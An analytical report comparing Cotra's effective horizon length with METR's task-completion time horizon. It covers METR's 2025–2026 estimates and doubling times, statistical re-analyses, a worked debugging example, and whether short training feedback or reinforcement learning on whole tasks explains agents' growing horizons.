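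If large projects could always be divided cleanly into shorter tasks, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because people on a large project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing six months of work so cleanly that nobody needed that understanding might itself take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed instead measuring the calendar time a large team needs. Ngo stopped the t-AGI scale at about a year for much the same reason, but Cotra's argument suggests that human working time becomes a poor measure well before a year.

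### The estimates and the trend

METR (2026) released an enlarged suite of 228 tasks on 29 January 2026 and re-measured 14 models on it. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. The table gives T50 on each suite, with 95% intervals in brackets. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is the one that Cotra reports.

| Model | Released | T50, original suite | T50, enlarged suite |
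|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes (28–94) | 60 minutes (32–106) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours (1.1–4.7) | 3.6 hours (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours (1.8–21) | 5.3 hours (2.8–12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 hours (5.3–66) |

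GPT-5's estimate rose by 55% between the two suites, even though the model was the same. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and to random noise. It also changed the software that runs the agents, which had a smaller effect. On the original tasks, the new software lowered GPT-4o's estimate from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 minutes to 164. These changes are well within the published intervals, but they show that a difference of 20 or 30% between two models means little.

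The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is very wide because the agent failed so few tasks that it's hard to estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. According to Cotra, the suite had 19 software engineering tasks that were estimated to take humans more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. When METR added an early estimate for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

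The growth rate is more certain than the level for any one model. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of T50 against release date and found that T50 had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. T80 had doubled every 204 days. As a rough check, the table's rise from two seconds in 2019 to an hour in early 2025 is about 11 doublings in six years, or one every six or seven months.

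Growth seems to have sped up since then. On the enlarged suite, the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 (interval 107 to 161) and 89 days for those since 2024. The original suite gave 165 and 109 days for the same periods, so the choice of tasks affects the trend as well, though less than it affects individual models. Doubling times can differ more between benchmarks. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from public software projects, they found a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for recent models on their own tasks. They suspect that the benchmark's time estimates are too low for its easier problems, because the estimates are meant to represent people who already know the code. That would make growth look faster than it was.

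Kwa and colleagues also read through failed runs. Of the 31 they examined from a late-2023 version of GPT-4, 12 consisted of repeating an action that had already failed, compared with two of the 32 from o1, a later OpenAI model. Failures from giving up too early rose from eight to 16, though o1's failures came from harder tasks. They concluded that newer agents were much better at adapting to their mistakes, an ability that matters more in long tasks than in short ones.

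METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) assesses public models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the update adds tasks estimated to take people much longer, as well as more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on the tasks that require judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news outlet The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

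Both of those figures are second-hand. Still, 3.6 months is about 110 days, which falls between the January doubling times for models since 2023 and since 2024. This suggests that the faster growth of recent years has continued but has not accelerated further. The comparison is inexact because the January figures come from a different set of tasks.

### What survives re-analysis

The long tasks, which determine the estimates for the newest models, have the weakest data. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January suite, and estimated the times for the other 26. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the tasks in the whole suite lacked a usable measured time.

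In a research note of 20 March 2026, METR (2026) listed the choice of tasks as a main source of uncertainty in time-horizon estimates. Only about 230 tasks covered lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, so the estimates depend heavily on which kinds of task happen to be common at a given length. The published intervals include this uncertainty, which is often a factor of two in either direction.

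Another source of uncertainty is the shape of the success curve. If a strong agent fails a few very easy tasks, the logistic formula can allow for those failures only by making the whole curve shallower, which tends to make T50 too long and T80 too short. METR found that reasonable alternatives would lower the T50 of recent models by up to 35% and raise their T80 by up to 100%. If both maximum changes applied to one model, a fivefold gap between T50 and T80 would shrink to less than twofold. The gap is therefore much less certain than it looks on METR's chart.

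*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much METR's results depend on its figures for how long tasks take humans. METR treats each of these times as exactly known, even if it comes from one or two people or from an estimate. Including the uncertainty in the times made the intervals for T50 14% wider. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, presumably because a failure after hours of work suggests that the task takes longer than the successful times indicate. If the human times were all too high or all too low by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

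The doubling time is less sensitive than individual T50 estimates to errors in the human times and to the choice of tasks. If METR's human times were all double their true values, every T50 would double too, and the ratio between any two models' T50s would stay the same. An unusually easy set of tasks would similarly raise the estimates for all models, which is why Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single point on it.

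This protection fails if the error depends on the length of the task. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had assigned its strongest people to the hardest tasks. In that case, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for short tasks, and true growth would be faster than METR estimated.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) finds that random errors in the human times can make the success curve too flat. This happens when measured times scatter around a task's true time, but not when true times scatter around a rounded estimate.

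Nguyen and Fithian examined the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which agents solved it, and let the relationship between difficulty and human time follow a flexible curve (a spline) instead of a straight line. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising T50 from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

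Nguyen and Fithian tested the flexible curve on families of tasks left out of the fitting, to check that it wasn't just fitting noise. It predicted success better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation, and some of these models' T50 estimates moved outside METR's original intervals. The two methods nearly agreed for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

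They also scored each AI's general ability on the tasks, without converting the score into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own improved horizons did. METR's horizons may therefore be a better guide to the models' relative ability on these tasks than to how long the tasks they can do would take a human.

The straight line might also fail for tasks longer than those in the January suite, none of which takes more than 30 hours. If week-long tasks were barely harder for AI than day-long ones, a small improvement in ability would produce a huge jump in T50. If they were much harder, T50 could stall while models kept improving. The longer tasks in METR's November update extend into this range, where the relationship between human time and difficulty has to be established again.

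## One task measured on both scales

H and T50 describe different things, as the table shows, but a single task is enough to compare their units. The task has a length in human working time, and it also has a value of H once a developer trains a model on tasks like it.

| | Effective horizon length (H) | Task-completion time horizon (T50) |
|---|---|---|
| What it describes | A training problem, meaning the tasks and the feedback on them | A trained agent, on a particular set of tasks |
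| Whose time it counts | The model's, in subjective seconds | A skilled person's, in working time |
| Where the number comes from | Usually a forecaster's assumption, which goes into an estimate of training cost | Test runs, compared with human times |
| What raises it | Slower, rarer or noisier feedback | More successes, especially on long tasks |
| Is a high value good news for capability? | No, because training costs more | Yes, at least for tasks like those in the set |

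### Three clocks

Suppose an online shop's software sometimes charges customers twice. The cause is a chain of five faults, each hidden until someone fixes the one before it. A good contract programmer who has never seen this software takes four hours to fix all five. An AI agent also fixes them, processing 100,000 tokens to do so.

The task takes a human four hours, which is the length METR would record even if the agent failed at it or took a week. METR describes a time horizon as the amount of "serial human labor" (work in which one step follows another) that an AI can replace at a 50% success rate. The task's length is not the agent's T50, which is estimated from many results. An agent with a T50 of one hour might well fix this four-hour bug, and that success would be only one of those results.

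We can convert tokens to subjective time using Cotra's figure that GPT-3 read 300 billion tokens in about 3,000 subjective years, or about 3.2 tokens a second. At that rate, 100,000 tokens take nearly nine subjective hours.

The figure of nine subjective hours is rough, because "human speed" depends on what the human is doing. Cotra, as quoted by Epoch AI, puts ordinary reading at three to four words a second. A token is about three-quarters of a word, so at that speed the same work would take five to seven subjective hours. But an agent that fixes bugs also writes, and Cotra puts good typing at slightly more than one word a second, which would give about 20 hours. A factor of four hardly matters for H, since its plausible values differ by a factor of a billion. It would matter a lot if someone compared the nine subjective hours with the contractor's four and concluded that the agent was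 half as efficient.

The agent takes about 17 minutes of wall-clock time if it processes 100 tokens a second. If it also spends 13 minutes waiting for test programs to run, it finishes in half an hour, eight times as fast as the contractor. METR doesn't report agents' running times, because they vary so much with the company hosting the model and the agent's setup. It limits the time and tokens an agent can use, and checks afterwards whether the token limit was too tight, but neither the agent's time nor its token count is used to calculate T50.

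Chips twice as fast would halve the 17 minutes without affecting the other two clocks. Waiting for tests adds only to the ordinary clock, because the model processes nothing while they run.

The longest values of H are practical only if subjective time passes much faster than ordinary time. A model that goes through a subjective year in an hour runs at nearly 8,800 times human speed. Cotra expected that training with such horizons would take too long unless the model ran thousands of times per second. People couldn't keep up, so she thought interaction with humans could supply only a tiny proportion of the training data.

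### Changing only the feedback

Now suppose a developer trains a model on many debugging tasks like this one. Each takes a contractor four hours and takes the model 100,000 tokens. This isn't enough to work out H, which also depends on how the developer scores the model's work.

Epoch AI gives a very simple example of how to count. If a model reads a sentence and answers "true" or "false", H might be the length of the sentence, because the model has to process that much before there is an answer to mark. Here is the same count for four ways of giving feedback on the debugging tasks:

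| Feedback during training | Tokens per signal | H, in subjective time | Human time for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signal at every token | 1 | 0.3 seconds | 4 hours |
| A test after each of the five fixes | 20,000 | 1.8 hours | 4 hours |
| One accurate pass or fail at the end | 100,000 | 8.8 hours | 4 hours |
| One pass or fail at the end, wrong a quarter of the time | 400,000 | 35 hours | 4 hours |

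The developer could get a signal at every token by recording experts fixing similar bugs and training the model to predict each token of the recordings. Cotra lists this kind of imitation among the ways to shorten H. But the signal measures how closely the model imitates an expert, and a model could do that quite closely and still fail to fix the bug.

Testing each fix gives five signals per attempt. For code, Cotra also suggests checking whether the program runs without errors, asking people to rate it, and looking at what a human collaborator changes. These signals arrive sooner than an evaluation of the finished job, but they can be misleading. A fix might pass its own test but make the next fault harder to find, in which case the true H is longer than the value in the table.

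If the task is graded only at the end, the model gets no feedback until it has gone through all 100,000 tokens. H might still be shorter than 8.8 hours if the model can learn most of what it needs from shorter exercises, as in Cotra's example of an agent that has to learn to move before it can learn to go left.

H in the last row is four times what it would be with an accurate test, because the test gives the wrong verdict a quarter of the time. Suppose a small change to the model raises its true success rate from 50% to 52%. The recorded pass rate then rises only from 50% to 51%, and a difference half as large takes four times as many attempts to detect. Even an accurate test wouldn't reveal a two-point improvement in one attempt, but Cotra's formula already multiplies H by a large number of samples, so the table counts one accurately tested attempt as one sample. A test that was wrong 40%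 of the time would multiply H by 25, to about nine subjective days.

From the first row to the last, H grows by a factor of 400,000, while the time a human needs for the task stays the same. Under Cotra's formula, the compute needed to train a model of a given size would also grow by a factor of 400,000, although the experiments by Hilton and colleagues suggest a smaller increase when the shorter horizon is very short.

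The task-completion time stays at four hours in all four cases only because they differ in what the training program receives, not in what the worker can see. If the contractor could no longer run any tests while working, the job would take longer than four hours. The task includes any test that the contractor or the agent can run while working, but not a score that the developer later uses to adjust the model.

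The human time can also change while H stays the same. Based on the gap Kwa and colleagues found between contractors and maintainers, a maintainer of the shop's software would need 13 to 48 minutes for the job. Timing the maintainer instead of the contractor would make the task much shorter on METR's scale but would not affect training.

The case in the third row probably explains much of the confusion between the two measures. When the only feedback is an accurate verdict at the end, and the model takes roughly as many steps as a person would, H and the human time are similar in size. In the example, H is 8.8 hours and the human time is four. Someone who pictures training as a long series of complete jobs, each graded at the end, will naturally treat the two as one number. But if the model learned to do the same job in 50,000 tokens, H would fall by half, and the task would still take the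 contractor four hours.

### Short and long feedback, short and long tasks

Since the feedback and the length of the task can vary separately, all four combinations are possible.

Customer service calls are short tasks, often lasting only a few minutes, and Cotra thought a developcould train a model to handle them using feedback with a short horizon. The model would first learn to predict ordinary text, then learn to predict what human representatives say in recorded calls, and finally train on people's ratings of its own calls. She used the length of an average call as a cautious estimate of H, but expected the real figure to be much lower because much of the training would teach the model to produce sensible English, where feedback comes at nearly every token. The right reply also often depends only on what the customer has just said, since one call may deal with several unrelated problems.

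Training feedback can come quickly even when the task takes a long time. A founder might spend weeks deciding whether to sell a company, but Cotra points out that people can usually break such a decision into small steps of reasoning. For example, the founder might reason that the offer is good because the company isn't worth more, and that it isn't worth more because it would need many more users. A developer could train a model on individual steps like these, chain many of them together to reach a decision, and then train the model to produce the final decision directly. None of the feedback would take weeks to arrive, provided that someone could tell a good step from a bad one.

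A person can play a hand of poker in about a minute. The result comes immediately but is mostly luck, so useful feedback takes much longer. If it takes 10,000 hands to tell whether a change has made the model a better player, H is about a week at one subjective minute per hand.

Waiting for an outcome does not in itself lengthen H. Suppose a bank employee takes ten minutes to approve a loan, and the borrower defaults two years later. If a model doing the same task reads the application, makes a decision and then does nothing more on the case, it processes only a few minutes of data for that signal. H would be somewhat longer than this, because reliable borrowers sometimes default and unreliable ones sometimes pay. The developer still has to wait two years for the result, which may be a serious obstacle, but the wait adds no computation in Cotra's formula. The two years would count towards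 H only if the model had to keep working throughout them and everything it did affected the outcome.

Proving a difficult theorem or writing a novel is a long task, and it also has long feedback if a human overseer judges only the finished work, as in one of Cotra's scenarios. She adds that the problems could be much the same as those a developer would use for training with short feedback, such as writing code or text, but with feedback at much longer intervals. A novel therefore doesn't have a long H just because it takes a long time to write. For example, a language model that learns to predict the text of existing novels gets feedback at every token.

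### Can a model have an effective horizon length?

In an online discussion of Cotra's draft, one participant said that GPT-3 had learned a great deal despite its very short horizon length. Another replied that "horizon length of GPT-3" sounded like a type error, a programmer's term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of thing, such as taking the square root of a name. On this view, a horizon belongs to a task, and GPT-3 can do many tasks.

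The objector did think that GPT-3 put an upper limit on the horizon of any task it could do, namely the 2,048 tokens that it can take into account at once. At Cotra's rate, this is about 11 subjective minutes. GPT-3's training data contained nearly 150 million stretches of that length, so it was no surprise within her framework that the model could do some tasks with horizons of thousands of tokens. (The limit makes sense for delayed feedback. It doesn't hold for noise, since a task could fit easily into 2,048 tokens and still need many attempts to produce a clear signal.)

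The first participant answered with Cotra's own definition, in which H is the number of subjective seconds per sample in training. By that definition, a trained model has an average H, so it makes at least as much sense to speak of the model's horizon as of a task's. The objector conceded that the definition allowed this, and suggested that the two horizons are the same in the report because its main scenario is training one model for one transformative job. They differ when a developer first trains a model on general text and then adapts it to many uses.

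The objector still thought a forecaster needs the task-based version. Human-level summaries and a human-level personal assistant should arrive at different times, even if both start from the same language model, and H is the only term in the formula that could plausibly explain the difference.

The debugging example supports the objector here. Suppose a model trains on 300 billion tokens of text, with a signal at each token, and then makes 10,000 debugging attempts of 100,000 tokens each, with one verdict at the end of each attempt. Its average H over all of training is 1.003 tokens. That figure is correct, but it would be almost the same without the debugging, and a reader couldn't tell from it that the model worked for nearly nine subjective hours before each verdict.

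The same debugging job gave four different values of H, so H is a property of the task and its feedback together, not of the task alone. Cotra uses the term in a similar way when she is being careful. She writes of the effective horizon length of a machine learning "problem", which includes how training measures success. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* assigns the horizon to "the associated task", which is fine as long as readers understand that the task includes its feedback.

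Cotra uses the term "horizon" more loosely elsewhere. One of her headings refers to "short horizon models", and the footnote about tasks that take people less than a minute mentions the "effective horizon length of GPT-3" on "downstream tasks". Downstream tasks are tasks people give a model after training, such as answering a question or translating a sentence. During training, GPT-3 was scored on its guesses at the next token, not on these tasks as such. H for a downstream task must therefore refer to a hypothetical training run on that task.

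The footnote is also where it is easiest to mistake H for T50, because it puts a model's name next to the time people need for the tasks the model can do. METR's measure applies to a model, so "the time horizon of GPT-5" is a valid phrase, although it leaves out the set of tasks and the success rate.

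## Whether short training feedback limits the length of tasks agents complete

H and T50 measure different things, but a short H could still limit T50. If a model gets nearly all its training feedback within seconds, it may never learn what it needs to finish a task that takes a person a week. The AI Futures Project makes this argument in *Beyond The Last Horizon*.

### The case for a limit

The AI Futures Project observes that people don't normally have horizons. A programmer who can write short programs can also write long ones. AI agents fail differently. When Anthropic's model Claude played the video game Pokémon, it spent hours wandering through levels that a person could finish in minutes, often forgetting where it was or repeating things it had already done. Extra time usually helps a person with a hard task, but it did little for an AI whose task was beyond its horizon.

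The group thinks models struggle with long tasks because they mostly practise short ones. It guesses that training is about 90% next-token prediction, 9% simple coding problems and short essays, and 1% everything else, because short exercises are cheap and easy to grade. People, by contrast, have practised tasks of every length by the time they grow up. They have taken countless steps, but have also written term papers, finished video games and kept up friendships.

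A company could have an AI write more term papers than any person has, but the AI Futures Project thinks people would still have two advantages. Evolution has been selecting animals that are good at long pursuits, such as finding a mate, for hundreds of millions of years, and people can learn from far fewer examples. A model might need a billion examples. It can easily make a billion next-token predictions, but playing a billion ten-hour video games would take ten billion hours.

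This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The percentages are guesses, and the group doesn't compare models that trained on tasks of different lengths. The contrast with people is also much weaker in METR's data than in everyday life. By METR's method, people had a time horizon of only about an hour. The AI Futures Project attributes this to participants giving up on long artificial tasks they had little reason to finish.

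Cotra described a milder version of the idea in 2020. She expected a model to be best at the skills it had practised most, so a language model would be more likely to contradict itself over a long story than to make a grammatical mistake. For her, the key question was how much of the training has to consist of long examples, which largely determines the average H. If predicting text taught a model nearly everything it needed, very few long examples would be enough. She thought different intuitions about this were an important reason the people she talked to disagreed about when transformative AI would arrive.

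The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used a similar argument to predict slow progress. Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, had said on his podcast that they expected reliable computer-use agents by the end of 2026. Such an agent could do someone's taxes by searching through emails and online orders, chasing missing invoices and submitting the form. Patel (2025) doubted this forecast, partly because longer tasks require longer training episodes. He argued that an agent has to do two hours of work before the work can be checked, and that processing images of a screen takes more computation than processing text. He also pointed to the shortage of recorded computer use for models to learn from.

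The argument assumes that feedback can come only at the end of a task. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that a model could learn on the job much as people do, by looking at its own work and noticing what went well. He thought that current models judged their own work less reliably than people do and learned less from each attempt, but that these were differences of degree and were already shrinking.

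In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel had thought this was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was progress in mathematics, where an AI had recently solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models can only do tasks about as long as the ones they practised, because there are too few problems of that size to practise on.

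However, fast progress in mathematics doesn't show that long episodes take few resources. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still holds that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive.

### How short feedback could be enough

Cotra gave several reasons why a model could learn long tasks from short feedback. One was that a strategy learned on short cases might carry over to long ones. She expected that a large enough model, trained on arithmetic with gradually longer numbers, would eventually handle numbers far longer than any in its training. Learning the actual rules of arithmetic is probably the most natural way to do well at every size. She added that people must generalise this way to some extent, since they can work towards results more than a generation ahead.

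A model could also chain short steps, like the founder in the previous section who reasons step by step about whether to sell a company. Cotra compares this to how DeepMind trained its game-playing systems AlphaGo Zero and MuZero. The system searches through many possible moves to find a better one than its first guess. Training then adjusts the model to choose that better move immediately, and the next search starts from the improved model. Each round extends what the model can do without a long search.

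The AI Futures Project describes how people handle very large projects one stage at a time. Mark Zuckerberg built Facebook over twenty years, first programming the website, then raising money and hiring people. He didn't need a special skill for twenty-year projects, because memory, organisation and planning let people treat a large project as a series of smaller ones. This weakens the group's own explanation. If long projects mostly require general skills like these, a model could learn them from tasks just long enough to need them, without practising a twenty-year project.

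Some long-range behaviour may also be simple enough to learn from a few examples. In Cotra's example of an agent that has to go left for 10,000 steps, nearly all the difficulty is in learning to move. She saw the small size of the human genome as a hint that there might be relatively little to learn over periods of several years. It's only a hint, because people learn much of what they know about managing long projects from experience and from other people.

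Human feedback can also replace feedback from a distant result. Small children do their homework and brush their teeth for immediate approval, which adults give because they know what will benefit the children years later. This works only if the person giving the feedback can recognise a good step. Cotra also noted that some valuable work naturally comes in short pieces, such as a venture capitalist's assessments of new companies. An AI might do these very well without being able to maintain professional relationships for years.

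Cotra thought developers could combine these methods, although building the necessary tools and experience would take time. She considered an H of a few subjective minutes more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020.

### A constant rate of failure

A simple model shows how T50 could grow a great deal with no change in feedback. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing during every minute of a task. The minutes are human working time, as in METR's measure. The formulas are the same as for radioactive decay:

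**S(t) = e^(−λt)**

**T50 = ln 2 / λ**

- S(t) is the probability of completing a task that takes a person time t.
- λ (lambda) is the failure rate, which is about 0.01 per minute if the agent has a 1% chance of failing each minute.

An agent would behave like this if each task were a series of steps and failing any step meant failing the task. Doubling the length of a task then squares the probability of success. In Ord's example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

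Small improvements in reliability have large effects on all the horizons:

| Chance of failing each minute | T50 | T80 | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 minutes | 22 minutes | 1 minute |
| 0.5% | 138 minutes | 45 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 0.1% | 11.5 hours | 3.7 hours | 10 minutes |

Suppose a developer trains a model only on one-minute exercises, with feedback after each, and halves its failure rate per exercise from 1% to 0.5%. T50 rises from 69 to 138 minutes, although the feedback still arrives after one minute. Ord's model also explains why T50 and T80 doubled at nearly the same rate in METR's data. If the failure rate λ halves every seven months, the horizons for all success rates double in that time.

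This argument assumes that long tasks fail only in the ways short tasks do, which may not hold. For example, an agent might lose track of what it has already tried, which is a bigger risk after three hours than after three minutes. Training on one-minute tasks would do little to prevent that.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent's failure rate starts at 1% per minute and rises by 0.01 percentage points with each minute of the task. T50 is then 54 minutes. Halving the starting rate raises T50 to only 78 minutes, and reducing it to zero raises T50 to 118 minutes. After that, T50 can't grow unless the agent gets better at keeping track of the task. Short feedback would limit T50 in this case, so it matters a lot whether agents become more likely to fail as a task goes on.

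### Does the data fit a constant rate?

If the failure rate is constant, T50 should be 3.1 times as long as T80 for every agent, because ln 0.5 / ln 0.8 ≈ 3.1. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated 59 minutes and 15 minutes, a ratio of about 4, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. METR's estimates for other models gave higher ratios, between 4.3 and 6.8 for OpenAI's main models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 10.6 in its original estimate for Claude Opus 4.5.

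The ratio of 10.6 does not decisively refute the model, because METR reads T50 and T80 off the same logistic curve and the ratio depends entirely on how steep that curve is. As described earlier, other reasonable curves give shorter T50s and longer T80s. Applying the largest changes in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) to Opus 4.5 would reduce its ratio from 10.6 to about 3.4, which is close to Ord's prediction.

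Other statisticians' estimates of T80 differ from METR's by even more. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, which changed the estimates of T80 by about a factor of ten. A statistician who does some work with METR replied under Moss's post that a similar model had given T80s about twice as long as METR's for recent AIs. The measured ratio is too uncertain to settle the question.

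Hamilton (2026) tested the constant rate more directly by fitting a curve that lets it change:

**S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^κ)**

Here s sets the overall time scale, and κ (kappa) sets how the risk changes during a task. A κ of 1 gives Ord's constant rate. The risk falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if it's above 1. Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every AI, with values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models. For people, κ was about 0.37. A κ of 0.6 implies that T50 is 6.6 times as long as T80.

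This changed Ord's mind, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) he accepted that the risk of failure probably falls during a task. He noted that if a person and an agent had the same T50, the person would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. But the curve fitted METR's data only about as well as METR's logistic curve, and gave estimates of the 99% horizon about 20 times shorter. Ord concluded that nobody knows how long a task can be if an agent has to complete it 99% of the time.

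Hamilton also found no clear relationship between κ and model capability. Better models failed less often at every stage. Taken at face value, this suggests that T50 grew mainly because agents got better at ordinary steps, and it gives no sign of the growing risk of failure that would make short feedback a hard limit.

The risk of failure can seem to fall as an agent works because some tasks are easier than others, as Ord noted in a 2025 footnote. If half of a set of tasks have a constant failure rate of 0.05 per minute and the other half a constant rate of 0.002, the combined success curve has a T50 of 48 minutes and a T80 of just under 10, a ratio of 5. The failure rate doesn't fall within any task, but the hard tasks account for most of the early failures, so the successes at longer lengths come mainly from easy ones.

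*Within-task hazards of AI agents* proves that any logistic success curve with a ratio of 4 or more could come either from tasks that each have their own constant failure rate or from tasks whose risk rises as the agent works. Even if the ratio of 10.6 for Opus 4.5 were exact, it would rule out only a single constant failure rate shared by all tasks.

Repeated runs of the same tasks can show whether longer tasks are disproportionately hard for agents. If each task has its own constant failure rate, an agent should be as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task of the same kind, because both require two hours without a failure. If agents succeed twice at one-hour tasks more often than they succeed once at two-hour tasks, the longer tasks must be disproportionately hard for them.

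This is roughly what *Within-task hazards of AI agents* found. For the median model on METR's enlarged suite, requiring a second success lowered the odds of success only about as much as making the task 1.6 times as long. No model's results clearly pointed to a risk of failure that falls during a task. For each of the five strongest models on the original suite, comparing runs from separate sessions pointed to a rising risk. On the enlarged suite, however, the evidence for a rising risk disappeared when the analysis included only tasks that METR had timed people on.

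Even a clear result would have two possible explanations. Agents might make mistakes that build up during a task, as one would expect from the AI Futures Project's account. Or tasks that take people twice as long might be more than twice as hard for agents from the first minute. Researchers would need to test agents on the same task at several lengths to tell these apart, and METR's data doesn't include such tests.

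### Reinforcement learning on whole tasks

T50 has grown faster since 2024, and one explanation is that training feedback became longer. Kwa and colleagues suggested that developers had begun using reinforcement learning to make models better agents, by rewarding the outcome of a long sequence of actions. If that is the main cause, agents improved at long tasks mostly because they practised longer tasks, and only partly because they became more reliable under the same short feedback. Kwa and colleagues thought this kind of training would probably keep growth above its earlier rate, but warned that it might give only a one-time boost from easy gains.

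*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, estimates that T50 was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Total training computation was still growing three- to fourfold a year, so faster growth in computation doesn't explain the change. The essay predicted that T50 growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets and developers could no longer expand it so quickly. The doubling time reported since then, about 3.6 months, shows no slowdown yet. Commenters on the essay noticed that T80 had been growing more slowly than T50, and some suspected that measurement noise had raised the latest T50 estimates.

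Longer reasoning at run time is another possible cause. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord found from OpenAI's published benchmark results that letting a model use 100 times as much computation to answer gave about the same gain as 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. On this view, much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from models learning to use longer outputs well. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the framing useful but the data on reinforcement learning thin.

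Models probably don't learn most of what they know from long episodes, because each episode provides so little information. Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, roughly estimates this information in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. During most of next-token training, each token provides about 3 bits, while a pass-or-fail result provides at most 1 bit per episode, however long the episode is. For reasoning problems of more than 10,000 tokens, that is less than 0.0001 bits per token.

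The figures are even lower for tasks like METR's. METR allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million tokens per task, counting input and output, and o3 had a T50 of about an hour and a half. Ord guesses that an attempt at a task of that length would take about a million output tokens. If so, training on such tasks would provide at most a millionth of a bit per token, because each attempt gets only one verdict. By the conversion used earlier in this report, a million tokens is nearly 90 subjective hours, spent on a task that takes a person 90 minutes.

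Even one bit is the best case. A pass-or-fail result is most informative when the agent succeeds half the time. Patel gives the formula, where p is the chance of success:

**bits per episode = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)**

A pass-or-fail result gives an average of about 0.47 bits of information if the agent succeeds 90% of the time, and only 0.08 if it succeeds 99% or 1% of the time. A model that almost never completes a long task therefore learns very little from attempting it. Next-token prediction and shorter exercises first have to make the model good enough to succeed fairly often, so training with long feedback depends on earlier training with short feedback.

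Developers can try to get more feedback from each episode by giving partial credit, training another model to estimate the final result partway through, or rewarding good early reasoning in an attempt that failed. Patel notes that DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the reasoning model R1, found it hard to make such methods work well for language models.

Ord cautions that these numbers are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that it may learn less in either kind of training. Bits also differ in value, since it is nearly always worth knowing whether an attempt succeeded but usually not worth knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

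The AppWorld training run described earlier used 259,200 attempts. If each had received only a pass or fail, the results would have contained at most 259,200 bits, or about 32 kilobytes. At 3 bits per token, GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens would have provided more than 100 gigabytes. So little information can't add much new knowledge about software or the world, but it might be enough to make a model use what it already knows more persistently and with fewer careless mistakes. This fits Cotra's suggestion that long-range behaviour may need few examples. Reinforcement learning on whole tasks could then be an important cause of the growth in T50, even though most of the model's abilities came from short feedback.

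Reinforcement learning can make a model very good at the kinds of task it practises, but Ord suspects that it brings fewer unplanned improvements on other tasks than next-token prediction did. If he is right, the rise in T50 on software tasks may not extend to work that is harder to grade.

Public evidence can't show how much each cause contributed. A new model usually differs from the previous one in its text training, its reinforcement learning and the number of tokens it uses per task. Developers rarely publish the length of their training episodes. DeepSeek is a partial exception, since R1 is known to have used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, and its May 2025 update about 23,000. METR tests only the finished agents, and the same T50 could result from fewer mistakes at each step, longer practice or longer reasoning.

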